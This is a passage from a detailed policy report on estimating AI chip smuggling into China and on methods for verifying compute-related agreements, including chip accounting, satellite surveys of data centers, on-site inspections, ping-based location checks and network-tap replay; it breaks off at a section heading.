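Nobody has measured what share of AI chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. The study gives the upper end of its range as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note.

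Applying one rate to every case is also questionable. Large schemes may be easier to notice than small ones. If so, multiplying the Supermicro case by four would add undiscovered schemes so large that investigators would probably have found them. However, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report in The Information that a single network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of those chips may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, but the total is larger than all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list combined, which suggests that very large schemes can stay out of public view for a while.

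### The market inside China

Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and The New York Times counted nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the average number of chips each sells in a year. For example, 75 dealers averaging 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so the total number smuggled in this example would be about 183,000.

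Sales per dealer are very uncertain. Epoch AI used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year and allowed for even larger dealers between April and July 2025. During those months the US government had blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of other Nvidia chips in China. The dealer model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

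Both models cover the same chips, since a smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and reach a buyer. Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion model. The resulting range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its lower end is higher than that of either model because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. Averaging makes sense if the models are independent measurements whose errors partly cancel. If one model is wrong, it would be safer to draw each simulated total from one model or the other, which would put the lower end between 180,000 and 230,000.

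The evidence for the two models overlaps. Several cases appear on both lists, and the servers the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro case. Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That claim is slightly stronger than its simulation supports, because about one in twenty simulated totals fell below 290,000.

### Comparing estimates for different years

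In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Its median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000, because it counts chips in 2024 alone, while Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents across 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI set the estimates side by side, with a 90 percent range for each. The 2025 figures in the middle column come from a model that ChinaTalk built for its supply count.

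| Year and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch AI's estimate is about 24 percent higher than CNAS's in chips and 54 percent higher in H100-equivalents. The second gap is wider because Epoch AI assumed smugglers brought in fewer of the older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100 to reach its own total of 452,000 for the two years.

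The think tank CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, front companies that run real cloud services buy in bulk and send part of the order to China. As a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

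The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and their sales. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both also relied on the Supermicro case. News of that one case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

An older forecast shows how wrong such ranges can be. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that smugglers could bring in about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and governments took no new measures against them. The 95 percent range was 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000, and even ChinaTalk's is above 200,000. As evidence came in, Grunewald went from estimating thousands to working on the CNAS estimate of over a hundred thousand.

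A more recent count is higher still. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware divided this by the power rating of a single chip to get between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips. The count would be lower if SemiAnalysis included power for the rest of the server or for cooling. The estimate also appears to include 2026 shipments, which Epoch AI's does not.

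For a government that wants to limit China's computing power, smuggled chips' share of China's own stock matters more than their share of worldwide sales. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is small compared with worldwide sales, and Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

### Two counts of China's whole supply

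ChinaTalk also tried to estimate all the computing power available to China, using two methods. Zakaria's count adds up the supply.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
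| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were far too high or far too low at once. If their errors were independent, a 90 percent range would be about 2.2 to 4 million.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated demand by adding up what chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses would need, and got 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Corvino estimated that chips serving users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so this work requires about 431,000 of them. Training requires about 128,000 more, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of China's fleet is working at any moment, because many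 chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for their next job. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

Zakaria and Corvino compared notes only after finishing, so the match is striking. But the demand figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that 20 percent of the fleet is working. At 10 percent the fleet would be 5.6 million chips, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 chips it divides by 20 percent already include chips waiting for work. Dividing only the chips actually running, about 271,000 including training, would give a fleet of about 1.4 million.

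The two totals also cover somewhat different chips. More than a third of the supply total is chips rented abroad, while Corvino's last step is meant to estimate the chips China has bought. ChinaTalk's claim to be right within an order of magnitude seems fair, but the matching medians give little reason to think the estimate is more precise than that.

### A material balance for chips

A verifier with access to a country's records could use the method nuclear inspectors apply to uranium and plutonium. Inspectors start with the stock at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with a new count. Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 H100s at the start of a year, receives 400,000 and retires 50,000. It should then have 1,350,000. If inspectors count 1,338,000, then 12,000 are unaccounted for.

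Some of that difference may be error. Clerks enter shipments twice or forget to record broken chips, and inspectors who count a sample of racks have to estimate the rest. Suppose the records have a standard error, or typical error, of 3,000 chips and the count has one of 4,000. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3,000² + 4,000²) = 5,000. The 95 percent range for the missing quantity extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2,200 to 21,800 chips.

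Zero is outside this range, so the inspectors have good reason to ask for an explanation. They cannot tell from the balance whether someone diverted the chips or forgot to record a shipment to the scrapyard. With a standard error of 10,000, the range would extend from −7,600 to 31,600, and the same shortfall could easily be due to estimation error.

The standard error also determines how small a diversion inspectors can expect to catch. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they should investigate any shortfall above about 8,200 chips. They would then have a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion of about 14,600 chips. This is about 1 percent of the stock, but at the speed Shavit assumed, that many H100s could perform more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, above several proposed limits on training.

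Serial numbers let inspectors learn which chips are missing as well as how many, but inspectors still have to see the chips or confirm their locations some other way. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia's audit found about 86,000. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If all of the chips are accounted for, Epoch AI's documented total of 282,000 H100-equivalents falls to about 171,000.

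A count can also be too high. American prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case set up substitute servers for auditors and moved identification labels onto them, which would have hidden the missing servers from an inspector who counted labels.

As in Iraq before 1991, even an honest and exact count covers only what is in the records. Suppose that in the example above, a secret factory makes another 100,000 chips and sends them to a secret data center. Those chips appear in neither the receipts nor the count, so the expected stock is still 1,350,000 and the shortfall is still 12,000. Smuggled chips are also missing from the records of the country that receives them. They may show up as a shortage in the country they came from, as investigators suspect in Megaspeed's case, but only if someone is keeping a balance there.

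### Production that never entered the books

To find undeclared production, a verifier needs evidence about factories and their supplies. Most advanced chips are relatively simple to count, because TSMC makes them and Nvidia reports the revenue. China's own chips are harder to count. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese production spans 540,000 H100-equivalents, a range three times as wide as the one it gives for legal imports. Part of the uncertainty is about performance, since outsiders have not confirmed that Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

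Huawei, which makes the Ascend series, is the largest Chinese producer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. It based its 2026 estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Most advanced AI chips need this memory, and China makes little of it, so if analysts know how much Huawei can get, they can estimate how many chips it can finish.

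Huawei's high-bandwidth memory comes from several sources, and some are no easier to observe than the chips. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI thinks these were enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Smugglers have brought in more since. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 430,000 chips with memory stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, 80,000 with newly smuggled memory and only 240,000 with memory made in China.

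The other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities. Huawei appears to have designed a version of its newest chip around it because the faster kind, high-bandwidth memory, was scarce. A verifier who tracked only high-bandwidth memory would miss half of Huawei's expected output for the year.

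## Observing data centers and locating chips

Trade and production records help estimate how many AI chips a country has, but not where they are. To locate them, a verifier can look for the buildings that house them, send inspectors inside, or use timed signals to calculate the farthest away a chip could be.

### What a large data center looks like from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building with tens of thousands of chips needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses this equipment to study sites for its public database, launched as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. According to the Federation of American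 Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can identify such features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, but they come often enough to show when builders clear land and finish roofs.

Analysts can also estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of a unit's fans predict how much heat it can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

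Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a building by dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the memory, networking and other equipment. For recent Nvidia servers, that equipment raises the power per chip by a factor of about 1.74. If a building has 100 megawatts for computing and each chip draws 1,000 watts on its own, the building can run about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which in this example means between 41,000 and 80,000 chips.

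The type of chip is another source of error, because it cannot be seen from outside. Epoch AI usually infers it from the date a building opened and the chips its owner was buying at the time. The same 100 megawatts could run about 82,000 of the older H100s, which draw 700 watts each.

Permits and company documents narrow the estimate. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators. Builders and suppliers also publish details. In a corporate report, the developer Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI found six sources on that site's power, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Analysts would have less evidence in a country that does not put permits online.

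Unfamiliar designs can cause much larger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much power, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with images of Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies and concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications are not enough alone. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project and reused some of its information, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's estimates.

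Even a perfect power estimate does not show who rents the chips or what they compute. Thermal images from drones can help show that a data center is operating. The next section covers how to test what it is doing.

### Finding a site nobody has announced

Epoch AI's database grew from 13 American sites at its start in November 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) to 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent, which leaves 21 to 70 percent at sites the database does not include. Most of those sites are probably not secret, since Epoch AI gives priority to the largest data centers, mostly in the United States, and many below 100 megawatts are missing.

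This coverage figure is not the probability of detecting a hidden site, because Epoch AI finds most of its sites through news, company statements, social media and other databases, and then studies them with satellite images. For example, it learned from The New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Analysts then searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

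None of these companies was trying to hide its buildings. A verifier searching for a secret site might have no news report to narrow the search to one county, and the owner might have chosen a less recognizable design. But analysts can also assess sites in countries that disclose less, once they know the location. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

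Smaller data centers are also harder to recognize in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or cities and lack the usual visual signs. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 41,000 H100s. At the speed Shavit assumed, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which exceeds every training limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. A country could therefore break any of those limits at a site smaller than those that analysts recognize most easily.

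### Inspectors inside the building

A verifier with an address and permission to enter can count the chips directly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure declared chips stay there. They think states could start immediately with existing technology if governments allowed access.

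*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes such a visit in detail. The paper is written for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, but an international inspectorate could follow much the same steps. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the inventory, so the sampling formula given earlier applies.

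The inspectors also check that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels. Avellar and Grunewald added these steps because of the alleged substitute servers in the Supermicro case. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm, so inspectors should check people's credentials too.

A building's design can help reveal chips missing from the declared inventory. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's layout with the design its operator declared, and AI inspectors could do the same with rooms, power lines and cooling. If a company declares 10 megawatts of chips in a building with cooling for 30 megawatts, inspectors should ask what the extra cooling is for. It may be for a planned expansion or an undeclared room.

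A count is valid only for the day of the visit. Cameras at the exits can show whether equipment left afterwards, and a tamper-evident seal shows whether anyone opened a rack. Seals suit stored plutonium better than working chips, because technicians have to open racks for repairs. Inspectors would need to match each broken seal to a repair record.

They also need a reliable list to check against. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has records of what companies shipped to a customer over time, but these do not show what the customer has now. American rules require inventory logs from one group of approved data centers, but not from chip owners in general. That group also reports twice a year.

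### How a chip can show its location

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so several groups have proposed checking chips over the internet. The usual method works as follows.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's digital signature but cannot produce it.
2. A landmark server, whose location the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
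3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The conversion is simple. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

*r* = *vt* / 2

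Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for up to 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 12 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometers. It cannot be in southern China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A very cautious verifier would use the full speed of light, because radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber. That would raise the limit to 1,800 kilometers, which still rules out Hainan.

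If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away through fiber, so it could be in either place. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, and an owner can add delay, so a slow answer is not evidence that the chip has moved. A quick answer is much better evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A missing answer is also ambiguous, since the chip may have been smuggled, switched off or scrapped.

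Several landmarks narrow down the chip's location, because it must be within the maximum distance from each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes methods that combine the delays into a single most likely position. This estimate is easier to map, but extra delay on one route can shift it, so it lacks the physical guarantee of the maximum distance.

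The signature shows only that something near the server holds the key. Scher and Thiergart see protecting the key as the main security problem, since a copied key would no longer indicate where the chip is. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could run the check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It is much less certain whether that area would withstand a government with physical possession of the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores one alternative, recognizing a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key.

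### A test on rented chips

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) combined timed signals with a hardware fingerprint and tried the method on rented chips. One was a B200, from the generation after the H100, and its provider said it was in a data center in Sofia, Bulgaria.

Alpay and Alpay first measured delays from the rented machine to 30 public landmarks. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometers, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. They then had 169 measuring devices around the world send signals to the machine. One device's delay was impossibly short because its registered location was wrong, so they excluded that device. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of the claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. Measurements for an older V100 chip elsewhere, whose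 nearest landmark was farther away, placed it within 270 kilometers of its claimed site.

The B200 result is accurate enough to identify a region and often a country, but not to distinguish two buildings in the same city. It also depends on knowing where the landmarks are, so parties to an agreement would probably want to install and check their own. The test measured where the machine's network connection responded, which is not quite the same as where the chip was. The fingerprint is meant to link the two. In the main comparison, it distinguished two chips of different models. Distinguishing two chips of the same model is harder, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

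Nobody in this test tried to deceive the verifier, and Alpay and Alpay say the method suits operators who cooperate. The 44-kilometer figure measures the method's accuracy under those conditions, not the probability of detecting a chip that someone has moved.

### CSET's comparison of costs

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, assessed ways of locating exported chips in a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals (which CSET calls ping-based verification) met all four criteria.

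Avellar and Grunewald rated similar methods for effectiveness, and agreed with CSET about the most important ones.

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Meets CSET's four criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting the site | High | Yes |
| Timed signals | High | Yes |
| Asking owners to send in chips | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| Inventory management software | Not rated | No |
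| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Not rated | No |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about asking owners to send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald would pick chips at random and demand them at short notice, which an owner who had sold them could not easily satisfy. CSET thinks mail-in inspections are not secure enough. They may disagree partly because they have different notice periods in mind, since an owner with several weeks could get a sold chip back. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that AI could produce convincing fake video.

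CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than timed signals. The low cost of timed signals helps explain why. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier estimated that setting up and running a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

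This is a strong result about relative cost, but a method that finds more chips per dollar can still miss most of them. Feldgoise said that timed signals have serious limitations, that physical inspections are useful for follow-up, and that nobody can know how much smuggling either would deter. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timed signals give little information about chips in shipping or storage. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk.

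Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This does not matter much for a treaty that limits where chips may be, but a treaty that limits training would need further checks.

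### American proposals in December 2026

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of tracking on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but as of December 5 it has not. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in November the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers without endorsing it.

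Eastland reports that either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy the act. CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure, so two chips could both comply while the evidence of their locations differed greatly in quality.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings from the chips to an Nvidia service. The software estimates location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software can also cryptographically confirm a chip's identity for the two newest generations, but not for the H100's generation.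 Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how audits will check locations.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is little more than 1 percent of the 7 million recent chips Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025. Owners who volunteer are also probably less likely to be hiding something, so a clean record among them would be weak evidence about the rest.

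### Tracking chips instead of searching for sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips and their supply chain instead of trying to detect secret data centers. Hidden sites may be hard to find, but the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, since a building matters only because of the computing inside it.

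Their other reason is distributed training, in which chips at several sites work together on one model. Developers normally prefer a few large data centers because data moves more easily between chips in the same place. But methods for training across sites are improving, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could accept some loss of efficiency.

A single site with 40,000 H100s would need almost 50 megawatts. If the chips were spread over 40 buildings, each building would need only about 1.2 megawatts, and inspectors would have to pick them out from the 10,000 or more ordinary data centers in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. A complete register of chips, however, would show 40,000 missing whether they were in one building or 40. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centers if it expects a well-resourced state to cheat.

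A register could miss undeclared stocks and chips made in secret factories, and one based on Nvidia's products would also miss Huawei's. Scher and Thiergart want verifiers to monitor data centers as well, but expect to learn more from the chips.

### What each result supports

| Evidence | Conclusion it can support | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and permits | A large data center exists here, with roughly this much power | Which chips it contains and who uses them |
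| On-site count | The declared chips were here on this date | Later movements and other buildings |
| Quick, correctly signed answer | The chip is within this distance of the landmark, if its key is secure | The exact building and the user |
| Search of a region that finds nothing | No recognizable site above a stated size is likely there | Smaller, disguised or scattered sites |

The claim that no other large site exists is the hardest to support. A verifier could test its search by giving analysts images of a region without telling them where the declared sites are. If they found 18 of 20 declared sites, that would suggest a detection rate of around 90 percent for ordinary sites of similar size. The rate for disguised sites would probably be lower, and this test would not show by how much.

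Chip records can also be used to estimate the maximum size of a hidden site. In the earlier example of a country with 1.35 million H100s on its books, the 95 percent range for missing chips went up to about 21,800. All of them in one place would need about 27 megawatts, well below the size that satellite analysts find easiest to recognize. A satellite search that found nothing would therefore be only weak evidence that those chips were not in use. It would be more useful against a state that might have a secret chip factory, because the number of chips missing from the records would then have no known upper limit.

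## Testing what a known cluster is used for

After finding a data center and counting its chips, a verifier still has to learn what the chips compute. One of the simpler rules to check would allow companies to use a cluster to serve users but not to train new models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes such a rule as one way to enforce a temporary pause, requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference.

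Training moves far more data than inference. A chatbot receives and sends text, which takes a few bytes per word. Chips that train a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, and a full update can be a trillion bytes. A verifier could record a cluster's traffic and check a sample of it later. The verifier could also limit the traffic enough to slow training while still letting the cluster serve users easily.

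### One request, from recording to replay

The two most detailed designs for recording traffic share an author, Cankaya. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, specifies the recording device. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which followed in June from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, describes the whole process.

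Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a recipe. The question and the answer both pass through a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic entering and leaving the data center. For each small group of data packets, the tap computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the data. The tap sends the verifier only the hash, which is called a commitment because it fixes the content of the copied traffic without revealing it.

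The company stores the full traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which requests. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the company for the data behind them. By then the company can no longer change the records, and it could not have known which ones the verifier would pick.

The company feeds the chosen records into an isolated group of computers inside its own building. These computers recompute each record's hash to confirm that the record is the original. They then replay each request by running the declared model on the recorded question and comparing the result with the recorded answer. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the check passed.

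A check can also fail for reasons that are not always clear. A company that cannot produce data matching the hash has plainly failed. But if the replay gives a different answer, the record may be false, someone may have logged the wrong software version, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases.

Random sampling keeps the number of replays small. By the formula in the first section, 3,000 checks without a failure give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent is 17 million requests a day, or the output of 200 chips if all requests take similar amounts of work. At the speed Shavit assumed, 200 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is more than the strictest training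 limit that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. With 30,000 checks without a failure, the bound would fall to 20 chips, whose yearly output would be below that limit.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

The verifier's tap could send out more than hashes, and the company could tamper with the tap. In the Oxford design, a glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the company a copy of everything the tap sends. The company then computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy.

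Replay is riskier for the company, because the computers used for replay handle the company's model and its customers' messages. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, so that the company, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. All must agree before any result leaves the building. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

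Storing the records looks affordable. In the Oxford estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips sends out at most 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing a year of that data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

Nobody has yet built the Oxford device. Its designers simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the traffic in their example. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Similar parts are already in use at Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange and uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya reports in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such equipment can handle 800 gigabits a second, though stock exchanges do not have to protect their taps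 from a hostile government that owns the building.

Better evidence may come from two projects under way. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

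### When an honest replay gives a different answer

Replay is most useful if an honest company can reproduce its answers exactly. Ordinary AI software does not guarantee this, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which the chip rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real AI chips usually keep more digits but perform billions of additions. The order of these additions can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together.

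These rounding differences are tiny, but they can decide which token (a word or part of a word) a language model writes next when two are almost equally likely. Because the model writes one token at a time and each influences the next, the rest of the answer may then diverge.

One remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reports that this slows its training runs by about 5 percent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek calls the overhead in its system minimal. Both reports describe software in regular use. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 5 percent slowdown is like losing 5,000 chips, which a company would notice but could probably tolerate.

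The alternative is to leave the software unchanged and record the conditions under which it ran. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, reproduced inference results bit for bit this way. A replay needs the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests in each batch). Only the batch size changes while the system runs, and it can be logged as a single number.

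Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), using software that imitates a chip's arithmetic. The original computation runs at full speed, but the replay is slower. Cankaya describes the program as an unoptimized proof of concept. The tolerable delay depends mostly on how many requests the verifier samples.

A verifier could also accept any answer close enough to the replayed one. This is easier for the company, but the company could use the permitted variation to send out data that the replay cannot check. The Oxford paper estimates this variation at about 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier measurements with one open model. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days.

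That is a worst case, since it assumes every chip is answering at full speed and the company controls all the answers. It is also a scaled-up estimate for a cluster nobody has tested. Still, the Oxford paper describes this as by far the largest remaining gap in its design, and exact replay would close most of it.

### Replaying a training run

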